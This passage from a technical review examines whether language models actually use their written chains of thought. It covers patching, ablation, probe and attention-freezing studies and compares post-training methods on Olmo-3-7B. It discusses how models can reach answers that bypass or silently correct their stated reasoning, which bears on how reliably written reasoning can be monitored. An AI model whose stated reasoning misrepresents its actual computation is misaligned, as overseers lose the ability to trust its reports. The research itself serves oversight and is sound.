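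| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% (layer 15) |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% (layer 19) |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% (layer 72) |

The single layer is where a probe for valid reasoning was most accurate. These rates have no control subtracted, so disruption may account for some of the changed verdicts.

The two runs have identical text up to the answer, so patching the answer's states in every layer should have almost the same effect as changing the words. For example, in one evaluation by GPT-oss-20B, the solution's text gave the first term of an expression as 21a⁵, but after the patch the model objected that the student had written 22a⁵. Overall, the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other in the three Qwen models, but they differ by 14 points in GPT-oss-20B, and the mechanism doesn't explain a gap that large.

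When Sun and colleagues patched each layer of GPT-oss-20B separately, they found high flip rates in the early layers. They call this unsurprising, since patching an early layer is similar to replacing the token. But they found "reasonably high" rates in the deeper layers where the probe was accurate, too. In Qwen3-235B, patching only layer 72 of 94 still had about half the effect of patching every layer.

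If the handover happened early, patching late layers would not have so much effect. But the toy trace ends with the next token, while these models go on to write a long evaluation. Each new token can attend to the answer's states in the layers above the patch, and whatever the model writes as a result becomes input to the first layer, so a late patch has many more chances to take effect. For phi-1_5, the CoT Mediation Index was above zero only in layers 21 and 22 of 24, but this explanation doesn't apply there because the index measured the answer's probability directly.

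### Moving states into a run without a rationale

Mehrafarin and colleagues took states from a rationale but put them into the last position of a prompt that forbids written steps. The answer starts from that position, so the mechanism predicts an effect that grows with depth. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. The table gives the share of patches that led to the right answer, averaged over problems, with each model's unpatched accuracy for comparison:

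| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No patch, direct answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Patch in an early layer | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Patch in a middle layer | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Patch in a late layer | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| Best single layer | 32.7% (layer 17) | 35.3% (layer 28) |

Success rises with depth, but patching early layers in Qwen raises it by only 5 points over no patching. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the information needed to solve a problem is concentrated in the middle and late layers.

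Qwen's highest success rate makes that conclusion doubtful because it came from patching layer 28, the last layer. Patches there could only determine the opening token. The model generated everything after that from the question and its own new text.

One example, from Llama's last layer, shows how much the opening of a rationale can affect what follows. The problem is to find the profit on a house that cost $80,000 and needed $50,000 of repairs. The original rationale gave the wrong profit. After the patch, the output opened with "increases the value of the house" and reached the correct figure of $70,000.

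Early patches have a similar explanation. After one layer, the state at a word contains little more than the word itself, so patching it into the last position is much like ending the prompt with that word. In a problem about jellyfish, patching in the state of "jelly" after the first layer was enough to make Llama correctly write 5 × 60 × 60 × 4 = 72,000, although that state is very unlikely to have contained the solution.

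Other results suggest that many patches worked by getting the model to reason in writing. A patched Llama was right 62.5 per cent of the time when it wrote out a full solution, but 10.8 per cent of the time when it gave just an answer, little better than without a patch. Patches using states from the first quarter of the rationale succeeded more often than those using states from the last quarter (33.6 against 22.0 per cent), even though most of the rationale's results appear later. When the model had ample room to write, a single well-chosen combination of position and layer in the first quarter recovered 80 per cent of problems.

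States from the end of the rationale seemed to carry something closer to an answer. When Mehrafarin and colleagues limited output to fewer than 25 tokens, which left little room for steps, states from the last quarter recovered the most problems. But this required searching at least 50 combinations of position and layer.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, also moved information into a plain run, but only at the final token in layer 2. They moved a set of sparse autoencoder features from a donor prompt, which had three worked examples before the problem, to a recipient prompt, which had the problem alone. They used two Pythia models, one with 70 million parameters and 6 layers and one with 2.8 billion parameters and 32 layers, on up to 1,000 GSM8K problems per condition.

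In the larger model, moving the 20 features that differed most between the runs usually raised the log-probability of the right answer. With a larger dictionary of features, moving just two features raised it by more than 3.2, which multiplies the probability by about 25. In the smaller model, the same operation did not reliably help and often lowered the probability.

The mechanism predicts almost no effect after two of 32 layers, because the final position has had little opportunity to gather information about the answer. The donor prompt also contains only solutions to three other problems and no rationale for this one, so the features can't carry steps towards its answer. They might instead convey that a worked answer comes next, which would make any sensible number more likely.

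Chen and colleagues report that random features often did better than the ones that differed most, with a gain of 4.3 compared with 1.2. They take this as a sign that the useful information is spread over many features. However, their description of the random draw varies. In the set-up, it covers the full dictionary. Nearly all of those features should be zero for any one input, so the swap would mostly replace zeros with zeros, which changes nothing. A large gain would then have to come from something else, possibly from passing the state through the autoencoder. If the draw covered only features that were active in the donor run, as the results section suggests, their reading is more plausible.

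Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to scale. But layer 2 is a third of the way through the smaller model and a sixteenth of the way through the larger one, so the difference could also come from relative depth. Patching at several depths in both models would distinguish these explanations.

### Removing shared features at the answer position

Wang and colleagues removed information from the answer position instead of bringing it in. They ran each model twice on a question, once with a direct answer and once with a rationale first, and kept only the questions on which the two answers agreed. At each layer, they used one sparse autoencoder to split the answer position's state into features in both runs. A feature is shared if it is active in both. They subtracted all the shared features from the state in the direct run and let the later layers continue. Their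 score is the resulting drop in the probability of the answer:

Δp = P(answer before the subtraction) − P(answer after it).

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. The questions came from GSM8K, from LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning about short texts, and from two sets of science questions, OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy.

Subtracting many features at once could damage the answer whichever features they were. If k is the number of shared features, the controls were to remove:

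- k random features that were active in only one of the two runs
- k random features that were active only in the direct run
- features active only in the direct run, chosen so that the subtracted vector had the same length
- the shared features together with k random features active only in the direct run

The first three left the probability almost unchanged, and the fourth had barely more effect than removing the shared features alone. When Wang and colleagues repeated the ablation in the run with the rationale, the shared features again had a large effect. On LogiQA, removing them caused 96 per cent of the drop from removing every active feature in Qwen3-8B, and 90 per cent in Qwen3-1.7B.

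Removing the k strongest features of the direct run, shared or not, lowered the probability only slightly more than removing the shared ones. The shared features may therefore matter mainly because they are strong, which makes these controls less decisive. The third control should rule out this explanation, but only if the unshared features are strong enough to make up a vector of the same length.

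A more basic problem is that a model could score highly on Δp without using its rationale. Such a model would compute the answer from the question in both runs, so the features at the answer position would be nearly the same, and removing them would stop the model from giving that answer. Wang and colleagues call Δp a measure of faithfulness, but the direct run contains no rationale, so an ablation there cannot show that a rationale had any influence. Keeping only the questions on which both answers agreed makes this worse, because the model can answer many of them without a rationale.

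The study is more convincing as evidence that the similarity of the two runs' features hardly predicts Δp. The features overlapped a good deal, but only 54 per cent of cases with above-median overlap had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Wang and colleagues report this difference of four percentage points as an 8 per cent increase (0.54/0.50 = 1.08).

The rationale's wording also did not reliably indicate which features mattered. When Gemma-2-9B answered a LogiQA question about Chinese folk art, for example, the shared features included one for transliterated Chinese names at layer 11 and one for translations from Chinese into English at layer 21. Across the examples, some influential features matched the content of the rationale, but others had no counterpart in it.

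Δp tended to be largest fairly late, as the mechanism predicts for the answer position. On LogiQA it peaked at layer 24 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B and at layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. But the mechanism doesn't predict the decline after the peak, since removing the features that encode the answer should do the most damage after the last layer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the final layers prepare the output and no longer work with concepts. The autoencoder may also capture less of the answer in those layers, so the ablation would leave more of it in place.

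Several of the profiles fit the mechanism even less well:

- In both Qwen3 models, Δp was high at most depths. It dipped at layers 12 to 14 in the 1.7B model and at layers 6 to 8 in the 8B model.
- In Llama-3.1-8B, Δp differed by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers. On LogiQA, the high values were at layers 18 to 20 and 23 to 25.
- Gemma-2-9B's Δp fell in late layers on multiple-choice questions but in early layers on GSM8K.
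- Gemma-2-2B showed a weaker and less consistent version of the opposite pattern, and was the one model without the usual mid-to-late peak.

Wang and colleagues propose that the rationale and the answer in Qwen3 are closely coupled throughout the network. But in early layers, the answer position has received very little information from earlier positions, so the ablation might simply remove features that mark it as the place for an answer. They report checks that the shared features are not just features that are active everywhere or that represent the answer itself. These checks are evidence against the simpler explanation, but they don't establish the coupling.

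A gradual movement of information would not produce jumps like Llama's. Each layer has a separately trained autoencoder, and differences between the autoencoders might account for some of the jumps. In Gemma-2-2B, Wang and colleagues tried a wider autoencoder and a sparser one. The scores correlated above 0.8 with the originals and the profile kept its general shape, though Δp was slightly lower in layers 15 to 20.

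Because the profiles vary so much, Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report either the peak Δp or the mean over all layers. In a model like Llama, the two could differ widely. The mean would hide the few layers with a strong effect, and the peak would tend to be too high because it is the highest of many noisy scores. Publishing the whole profile avoids both problems.

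## What a test at a single layer can miss

Suppose a researcher patches a rationale after layer 20 of a 32-layer model, finds that the answer never changes, and concludes that the model doesn't use its rationale. That conclusion could be wrong for three reasons. Later token positions may have copied the relevant information from the rationale before layer 20, another part of the network may carry the same information, or the patch may change how the rest of the network works. Choosing a better layer can fix the first problem, but the other two can occur at any layer.

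### Two routes that carry the same fact

The question is again A=2+B, B=1+3, with the rationale B=4 and the answer 6. The donor's rationale is B=6, which would make the answer 8. In this invented model, the position that produces the answer reads the value of B from the rationale twice, in layer 8 and in layer 16. If the two readings agree, the model uses that value. If they disagree, it uses the one that fits the question, which is 4.

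| States at the rationale's positions | Read in layer 8 | Read in layer 16 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's own throughout | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Donor's from layer 12 onwards | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Donor's up to layer 12, then the recipient's own | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Donor's throughout | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The answer changes if and only if both readings change. A researcher who patched only after layer 12 would measure a follow rate of zero and might report a complete bypass. Patching after layer 4 would reveal the effect, provided the donor's value lasted at those positions until layer 16.

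Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that overdetermination biases most causal work on neural networks, because a test that removes one cause at a time will miss every cause that has a backup. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that breaking a working run and restoring a broken one each miss some causes, so a researcher who doesn't know how the causes combine has to test in both directions.

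Mueller also warns against assuming that if one event affects a second and the second affects a third, the first must affect the third. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved. The same is true when GPT-4 corrects the steps that Paul and colleagues planted. The planted step leads to a correction and the right answer depends on the correction, but GPT-4 would have given the same answer without the planted step.

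### When the rest of the network compensates

A network can also compensate for a patch through a route that contributed little before it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed much more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less.

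In the middle of the network, these two reactions together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that contributes 2 points to the answer's logit would lower the logit by only 0.6 points.

McGrath and colleagues describe the extreme case with a small formula. Let u be the input, let x normally equal u, and let the output be

y = x + f(x, u), where f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

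In an ordinary run, f is zero and the whole output, u, comes from x. If a researcher sets x to 0, f becomes u and the output stays the same, so the measured effect of x is zero.

An earlier study of GPT-2 small found similar backups and attributed them to dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. The model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. The paper studied factual recall and the outputs of whole layers, not rationales, but it gave an early reason not to assume that a component is unimportant because its measured effect is weak.

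Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related effect in ordinary runs without ablation. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes pushed in the direction of the missing contribution instead, mostly early in the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, these corrections were most frequent at numbers, dates and punctuation, which are common in mathematical rationales.

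This matters most for experiments that add a direction or ablate a feature after one layer, since the next layer may cancel part of the change. A patch of the whole state should be less affected, because the next layer can correct the donor's state much as it did in the donor run. GPT-2 and the Phi models didn't show the pattern. Researchers have tried many patching methods on GPT-2 small, and their experience may not carry over to newer models.

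### Effects that the patch itself creates

The opposite mistake is to see a changed answer and conclude that the model normally uses the patched states. The earlier example of the directions u and v showed how swapping a learned subspace can produce this misleading result, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* found a real case in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model chooses between two names. Patching one learned direction inside the feed-forward part of layer 8 removed 46.7 per cent of the correct name's lead, but patching the full activation there increased the lead by 8 per cent.

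That part of the layer computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. When the researchers removed the component of their direction that had no later effect and patched along the rest, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent, so the original result was largely an artefact. A direction in the full hidden state after the same layer passed this check, with an effect of 141 per cent before and 128 per cent after. An effect above 100 per cent means that the wrong name scores higher than the right one on average. Patches to hidden states therefore seem less prone to this illusion than patches inside a layer.

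An edit can also push a state outside the range that occurs in ordinary runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that this happened with three common methods: adding an average difference between two groups, rebuilding a state with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping a learned subspace. They also constructed a small network to show why it can mislead. The network answers A if any of three units is active. One of the units computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and is active only when the result is above zero. Only four states occur naturally:

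| State (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) | Right class | x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | A | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | A | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | B | −1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | B | −2 |

No natural state activates this unit. Subtracting the average B state from the average A state gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit computes 0.5. The other two units stay inactive, but the network answers A. That answer came through a unit that plays no part in ordinary runs, yet the experiment seems to confirm that the difference vector represents class A.

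In a longer version of the example, the same edit produces A in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how far edited states lie from natural ones and repeating each intervention in varied contexts. When they added a penalty for unnatural states to the training of a subspace search, the edited states moved closer to natural ones without a loss of accuracy. They say the penalty lowers the risk but does not remove it.

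Copying whole states from a real run avoids much of the problem, because each state has occurred naturally. But the patched run combines states that did not occur together, such as states computed for one sum and a question about another. A model that has learned to deal with errors in text may process that mismatch differently from its own consistent reasoning.

### Three-digit sums in GPT-OSS-20B

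In the Brown University study *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) report evidence that this happens. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on adding two three-digit numbers, which it may well be able to do without any working. They built 256 rationales from a template based on the model's own style. For 264 + 435, the working would be 264 + 400 = 664, 664 + 30 = 694, 694 + 5 = 699, and the text would then give the total twice more.

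The first experiment tested whether changing one number in the text changed the next result to match. If the second 664 becomes 764, for example, a model that does the sum as written should continue with 794 instead of 694. Across five such steps, the next result matched the change an average of 39.3 per cent of the time. Even where the model only had to copy the total from the previous line, it copied the changed total about half the time and gave the original one otherwise.

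By itself, 39.3 per cent suggests that the model uses its working less than half the time. But each number appears more than once, and an appendix shows what happened when Kang and colleagues changed the copies separately and together:

| Number changed | Next result follows the change |
|---|---|
| First 664, the result of the first sum | 9.4% |
| Second 664, the start of the second sum | 21.1% |
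| Both | 100% |

The toy model above behaves the same way, and the final answer to the user followed the pattern too. That answer never changed when only the last statement of the total was edited, but it changed 99.2 per cent of the time when the last two statements were both edited. So the written numbers can completely determine the next result, and the average is low largely because some edits left another copy in place.

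For the step that computes 694, Kang and colleagues then patched hidden states instead of text. The donor was a consistent rationale for a problem with a different hundreds digit, such as 264 + 535. When they patched a single layer from 5 to 19, the model mostly gave 794, which has the donor's hundreds digit. When they patched an earlier or later layer, it mostly still gave 694.

The patch fails at late layers, as is usual once the information has moved to other token positions. Its failure at early layers is more surprising, because an early patch is close to an edit of the text and should give the later layers the best chance to use the new number. A researcher who tested only layer 2 would have found little effect and could have concluded that the model bypassed its stated rationale.

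The last experiment held attention fixed. Kang and colleagues ran 20 other problems and saved the attention patterns, which record how much each head attends from each position to every other. They then changed the second 664 in the text of the original 256 problems and forced the model to use the saved patterns. The positions match because every rationale follows the same template.

| Attention during the edited run | Next result follows the change |
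|---|---|
| Free to respond to the edit | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from unedited problems | 73.3% |
| Fixed to patterns from edited problems | 14.7% |

The last row is the control. Forcing a pattern from another run on the model raises the rate only if that run had no edit.

Kang and colleagues conclude that the early layers detect that the number doesn't fit, and that attention then shifts to other sources of the right result. A patch at a middle layer comes too late for the early layers to detect a mismatch, and the state it inserts comes from a text in which the number did fit. They also patched every layer up to a given depth, and the results closely resembled those from single-layer patches. If later positions detected the error by attending to the number's early states, these cumulative patches should have failed at every depth. They therefore think that the network marks the mismatch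 in the number's own hidden state, at around layer 4 or 5.

The model's behaviour when it can keep writing fits this account. A second language model classified 3,072 continuations of edited rationales. About two-thirds openly corrected the error, and 12 per cent carried it through to a wrong answer. The rest reached the right answer without first mentioning the error, often by adding a step that cancelled it.

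### Other ways to read the same results

The fact that attention depends on content could explain these results without a tampering detector. An induction head at the second 664 can find the first one, but at an inserted 764 it has nothing to match, so its attention goes elsewhere. Attention would then shift whenever the two copies disagree, without any internal signal that the text was altered. This would also explain why the model follows the new number every time both copies are changed, even though that number still contradicts the question. A general check against the question should have caught that edit too.

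The window from layer 5 to layer 19 has another possible explanation. By the middle layers, the donor's state at 764 may already carry the donor's next result as well as the number. Because the two problems differ only in the hundreds digit, that result is 794, which is also what the recipient gets by adding its own 30 to 764. The score is therefore the same whether the model adds 30 to the patched number or copies the finished sum. A donor with a different tens digit could separate the two cases. If its next step were 764 + 50 = 814, an answer of 794 would show that the patch brought in only the number, and 814 would show that it brought in the result.

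Sun and colleagues used the same model to grade other people's solutions and found high flip rates for patches in early layers. The two findings are compatible if early layers detect a wrong number. Detecting it changes the verdict when the model is grading, which counts as an effect. When the model is doing addition, detecting the wrong number helps it keep the right sum, which counts as no effect.

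Kang and colleagues looked directly for a mark left by the edit, with mixed results. They took a direction that other researchers had found to make models backtrack, called it "doubt", and subtracted it at layer 12. The next result then followed the edit 56.6 per cent of the time, up from 21.1 per cent, while random vectors of similar size had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between edited and unedited states was small and almost unrelated to the doubt direction. Subtracting doubt may simply make the model less inclined to question any number, whether or not an edit had raised its doubt.

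The frozen-attention result also depends on the step. In the step that copies the total, both kinds of frozen pattern lowered the rate, and the researchers suspect that freezing damaged the model. They had clean evidence for one step of one easy task, and saw similar but mostly weaker layer patterns in a few other steps.

We still can't infer from a weak effect that the model didn't use its rationale. Whether the model detected the edit or the copies just disagreed, the edit changed which sources the model relied on. Neither figure directly measures ordinary use, because the 21.1 per cent was measured with a contradiction in the model's working and the 73.3 per cent comes from a run with two interventions.

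### Probes that recognise edited reasoning

The detection account holds only if information about the mismatch is present within about five layers. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata reported in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (February 2026) that probes can detect edited reasoning even earlier. They made seven kinds of edit to rationales written by reasoning models. Some added a false fact or a wrong step, some inserted random characters or a passage from Wikipedia, and one reworded correct reasoning.

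For each kind of edit, the researchers compared 600 edited texts with 600 unedited ones. They recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer and trained a linear probe on 960 of the texts. The probe's accuracy on the other 240 rose sharply right after the first attention layer and stayed high in later layers.

The probes may have recognised style more than error. They were most accurate on the reworded rationales, reaching up to 0.996 in later layers, although the rewording was meant to leave the content unchanged. The models also expressed the least doubt after this edit, questioning the reasoning in about 8 per cent of the following sentences, compared with 15 per cent in untouched rationales. After most other edits, doubt rose at once and returned to normal within about five sentences. Changing one digit, as in the addition experiment, barely affects style, so these probes don't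 show how early a network could register such a change.

A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared probes and patches layer by layer in an image model that counts objects. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the objects' positions with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but patching those positions changed nothing. In the middle layers, probes did much worse at the same positions, but patches there changed the model's count.

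Models are not good at reporting such edits either. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found only very modest accuracy in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, and the models did about as well on other models' rationales as on their own. A hidden state can contain information that the model never puts into words, so this finding is consistent with the probe result. But it means researchers can't find out by asking the model whether an edit disturbed it.

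A more useful probe would predict how the model responds to an edit. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's hidden states before, at and after an altered step to predict whether the model would bypass the error or carry it forward. On balanced data, the probes were 13 to 29 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common outcome. Leaving out positions changed their accuracy by at most 1.8 points, so the probes may have relied partly on the question's difficulty, which the hidden states could reflect before the error appeared. To show that a detection signal redirects the model, a researcher would have to remove the direction the probe found and check whether the answer then followed the edit more often. The closest attempt in the addition experiment subtracted the average difference between edited and unedited states. This raised the rate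 at which answers followed the edit only from 21 to 31 per cent, and only after the researchers enlarged the vector.

### Remedies and what they cost

A layer sweep, which patches every layer in turn, would have revealed the window in GPT-OSS-20B that a test at layer 2 or layer 22 would have missed. With one control patch per layer, a sweep over 200 pairs in a 32-layer model takes 12,800 runs. A sweep still misses backups that no single patch reaches.

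Patching a window of several consecutive layers limits drift and can also affect more than one point where the model reads the same fact. However, it locates the effect somewhat less precisely by depth, because the effect might depend on any combination of layers in the window.

Cumulative patches, which run either from the first layer up to layer ℓ or from layer ℓ to the last, can show whether a fact has to change early, late or throughout. In the toy model, patching from the first layer to layer 12 fails, and so does patching from layer 12 to the last. Only patching the full range works, which suggests that the model reads the fact twice, once before layer 12 and once after it. Each series of patches takes as much compute as a sweep, and wider ranges bring in more of the donor's question along with its rationale.

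Facts repeated in a rationale similarly require patching several positions at once. A ten-step rationale has 45 pairs of steps and 1,023 possible combinations of one or more steps, so it is more practical to patch all the copies of a number first and then restore them one by one.

Preventing all later positions from attending to the rationale at any layer closes every route from it to the answer, including any backup routes. This takes only one extra run per problem, but it reveals little more than deleting the text would. Blocking attention only from a certain layer upwards is more informative, because it shows the last layer at which later positions need to read the rationale.

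**Freezing attention** stops the model from shifting its attention in response to an edit, but feed-forward layers can still compensate, as they did in *The Hydra Effect*. The texts must match token for token, which rules out most rationales that models write freely. Freezing also takes a lot of memory. For a 300-token text in a model with 24 layers of 64 heads, one saved pattern contains about 69 million numbers. Kang and colleagues needed 5,120 runs for each kind of pattern because they combined every problem with 20 saved patterns.

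### A short protocol

These tests work best in an order that starts with the largest intervention:

1. Replace the whole rationale in the text with a consistent one that supports a different answer. Then patch its hidden states at every layer. If the answer follows, the rationale's content can drive it, whatever a single layer shows.
2. Sweep the layers one at a time, with a control patch at each. Choose the best layer on half of the pairs and measure its effect on the rest.
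3. Where the sweep finds nothing, try windows and cumulative patches, and change all copies of a fact together. An effect that appears only now is a sign of redundancy or drift.
4. If the texts share a layout, repeat the text edit with attention frozen to patterns from unedited problems, and use patterns from edited problems as the control. The gap between the two shows how much shifting attention hides.
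5. Block attention to the rationale at all layers, then restore it and block attention to the question instead. This shows whether either source is enough without the other.
6. If patching a direction or feature has an effect, patch the whole state at the same place, measure how far the edited states lie from natural ones, and repeat the test in other contexts.

Steps 1 and 2 are feasible for most open models, and they are enough to prevent the worst mistake. If the full replacement changes the answer but a patch at layer 20 does not, the model can use its rationale and layer 20 was the wrong layer to test. If the full replacement doesn't change the answer either, the model may still use a rationale that agrees with the question, and steps 4 and 5 can reveal this.

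## How supervised, preference and reinforcement training compare

After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, developers usually train it further by one or more of four methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example responses. Distillation is SFT on responses written by a stronger model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from pairs of responses, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own responses, and a program rewards those whose answers it confirms are correct.

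It isn't obvious which of these methods should make a model depend more on its rationale. RLVR might, because a model that works things out in writing will get more answers right. But the reward usually depends only on the answer and its format, so the model gets the same reward if it reaches the answer some other way. None of the four standard methods acts directly on the rationale's hidden states, unlike the consistency loss that raised the follow rate in Ananthula and Kumarappan's two-layer models from 31 per cent to between 73 and 89 per cent.

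### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison of training methods starts from one base model, but the comparison of Phi-4-mini-reasoning with phi-4 used two. Even successive versions of one model differ in more than the training method, because each training stage usually adds new data.

The problems should also be the same, and about equally hard for both models. A model that can answer a question unaided has less need of a rationale, so a difference in dependence may only reflect a difference in ability. Baseline accuracy also limits how far accuracy can fall. If an edited rationale lowers one model's accuracy from 90 per cent to zero and another's from 70 per cent to zero, neither model gets any answers right, although the falls differ by 20 points. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides each fall by the largest one possible.

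For interventions on hidden states, the experimenter should match layers by their share of the network's depth, not by their number.

### Separating the writer from the reader

Most experiments test each model on rationales that it wrote itself. Suppose two models both get 80 per cent of problems right without a rationale, and that writing one raises model A to 90 per cent and model B to 84. A may write better rationales, or it may make more use of whatever is written. To find out, an experimenter can give each model the other's rationales, placed in its context as if it had written them. These invented figures show what would happen in each case:

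| Accuracy | If A only writes better | If A only makes more use of the text |
|---|---|---|
| A reads A's rationales | 90% | 90% |
| A reads B's rationales | 84% | 90% |
| B reads A's rationales | 90% | 84% |
| B reads B's rationales | 84% | 84% |

When each model reads its own text, the two cases look identical. Only the swapped rows tell them apart.

Swapping mostly correct rationales is a weak test of whether a model's answer depends on its rationale, because the rationale and the question support the same answer. A rationale that leads to a wrong answer is more informative if the model would have answered correctly without it.

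### Olmo-3-7B after each stage of training

Dalton (November 2026) carried out such a swap with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. The Allen Institute for AI trained this model by SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and released a version after each stage. The task was to add two numbers of two, four or six digits.

The versions have to be compared on the same problems, because Dalton counted only sums on which a model finished its reply both with and without a rationale. The RLVR version often failed to stop writing on long sums, so only 63 of its 128 six-digit problems counted, compared with 127 for the SFT version. Without a rationale, the SFT version got 79.1 per cent of its counted sums right and the RLVR version 86.9 per cent. On the 290 problems that both versions finished, their accuracy without a rationale was almost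 identical, at 86.6 and 86.9 per cent.

On those same problems, writing a rationale added 2.4 points for the SFT version and 6.2 for the RLVR version. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between these gains runs from −2.1 to 9.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The DPO version did slightly worse with a rationale than without one, but this could also be due to chance.

For the main swap, Dalton used 77 problems on which all three versions had written a usable rationale, and gave every rationale to every version. The three did about equally well when they read the same text, and all of them did best with the RLVR version's rationales. A separate swap on 100 shorter sums gives exact figures:

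| Accuracy | SFT version's rationales | RLVR version's rationales |
|---|---|---|
| SFT version reads | 89% | 96% |
| RLVR version reads | 91% | 95% |

Changing which version writes the rationale matters more here than changing which version reads it. The better rationales helped the SFT version by 7 points and the RLVR version by 4, a difference of −3 points (interval −8 to 1). RLVR, together with the DPO before it, seems to have improved the rationales the model writes, but there is no sign that the model makes more use of them.

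The readers may simply have adopted the answer each rationale was leading to. When the writers finished their own rationales, 90 of the SFT version's and 97 of the RLVR version's ended in the right answer, and every figure in the table is within two points of the matching count. Neither reader needed the rationales to solve these sums, since they got 99 and 98 per cent right when asked directly.

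On ten problems, the SFT version's rationale led to a wrong answer although both versions were right without it. The SFT version followed the wrong rationale all ten times, while the RLVR version followed it seven times and gave the right answer the other three. This is the closest the study comes to measuring a follow rate, and it suggests less dependence on the rationale after RLVR. But if both versions were equally likely to recover the right answer, all three differences would favour the same version a quarter of the time. The rationale was also the SFT version's own text, which may have made that version more likely to follow it.

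### Blocking attention to each type of step

Dalton also tested which parts of a rationale matter by blocking attention to one short piece at a time in every layer. The 5,598 pieces were headings, bullet points and sentences from 202 rationales written by the SFT and RLVR versions. All three versions read each rationale with its text held fixed. A piece's importance was the average per-token Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the block, taken over the answer or over whichever later piece changed most.

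Dalton then grouped the pieces by their wording. Pieces that use a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", and pieces that pick out a digit from the question were more important in the DPO and RLVR versions than in the SFT version. Formatting and repetitions of the question mattered little in any version. On subtraction, the versions differed less in how much the borrowing steps mattered.

Most of the increase in sensitivity came with DPO. Blocking a piece of the rationale changed the predictions for the next piece by an average of 0.75 in the SFT version, 1.32 in the DPO version and 1.42 in the RLVR version. Yet the DPO version gained no accuracy from its rationales, so a model can be sensitive to its rationale without benefiting from it.

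Confidence may also account for some of the increase. Suppose a block leaves a model evenly split between two tokens. The divergence is 0.37 if the model gave its preferred token a probability of 0.9 before the block, and 0.69 if it gave 0.999. A version of the model that was only more confident in each next token would therefore score higher. On average, blocking a piece of the rationale made the original answer's tokens more likely, wherever the piece stood, so a large divergence did not mean that the model was close to changing its answer.

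In a follow-up, each version continued from the same opening, written by the RLVR version, while the block stayed in place. Blocking only the statement that used a carry did little more damage than blocking a random piece, probably because the statement before it also gives the carry. Blocking both did much more:

| Sums answered correctly | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No block | 92.9% | 78.6% | 92.9% |
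| Two random pieces blocked | 89.3% | 71.4% | 78.6% |
| Both carry statements blocked | 57.1% | 60.7% | 53.6% |

The losses, after subtracting the random control, are 32 points for SFT, 11 for DPO and 25 for RLVR. The SFT version, which had the lowest importance scores, lost the most. Dalton's main measure counts changes in the one digit that the carry affects. By that measure, the damage clearly exceeded the control only in the RLVR version. Dalton found no significant difference between the SFT and RLVR versions.

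The samples are too small to rank the three training methods. Dalton lists 51 problems for this test, but all nine percentages match counts out of 28. If 28 is the true sample size, the gap between 32 and 25 points is only two problems. The block also changed other digits and stopped some replies from finishing, so the loss of the carry can't explain all of the damage.

### Probes and interventions on the carry

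Training also made little difference to how well probes could read the carries from the hidden states. At the last token of the question, probes for the carry into a column were right 71 per cent of the time in the SFT version and 74 per cent in the RLVR version, compared with 57 per cent for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the rationale, the probes reached only 57 and 61 per cent, so the results there are similar mostly because the probes found little in either version. Dalton did not probe the DPO version.

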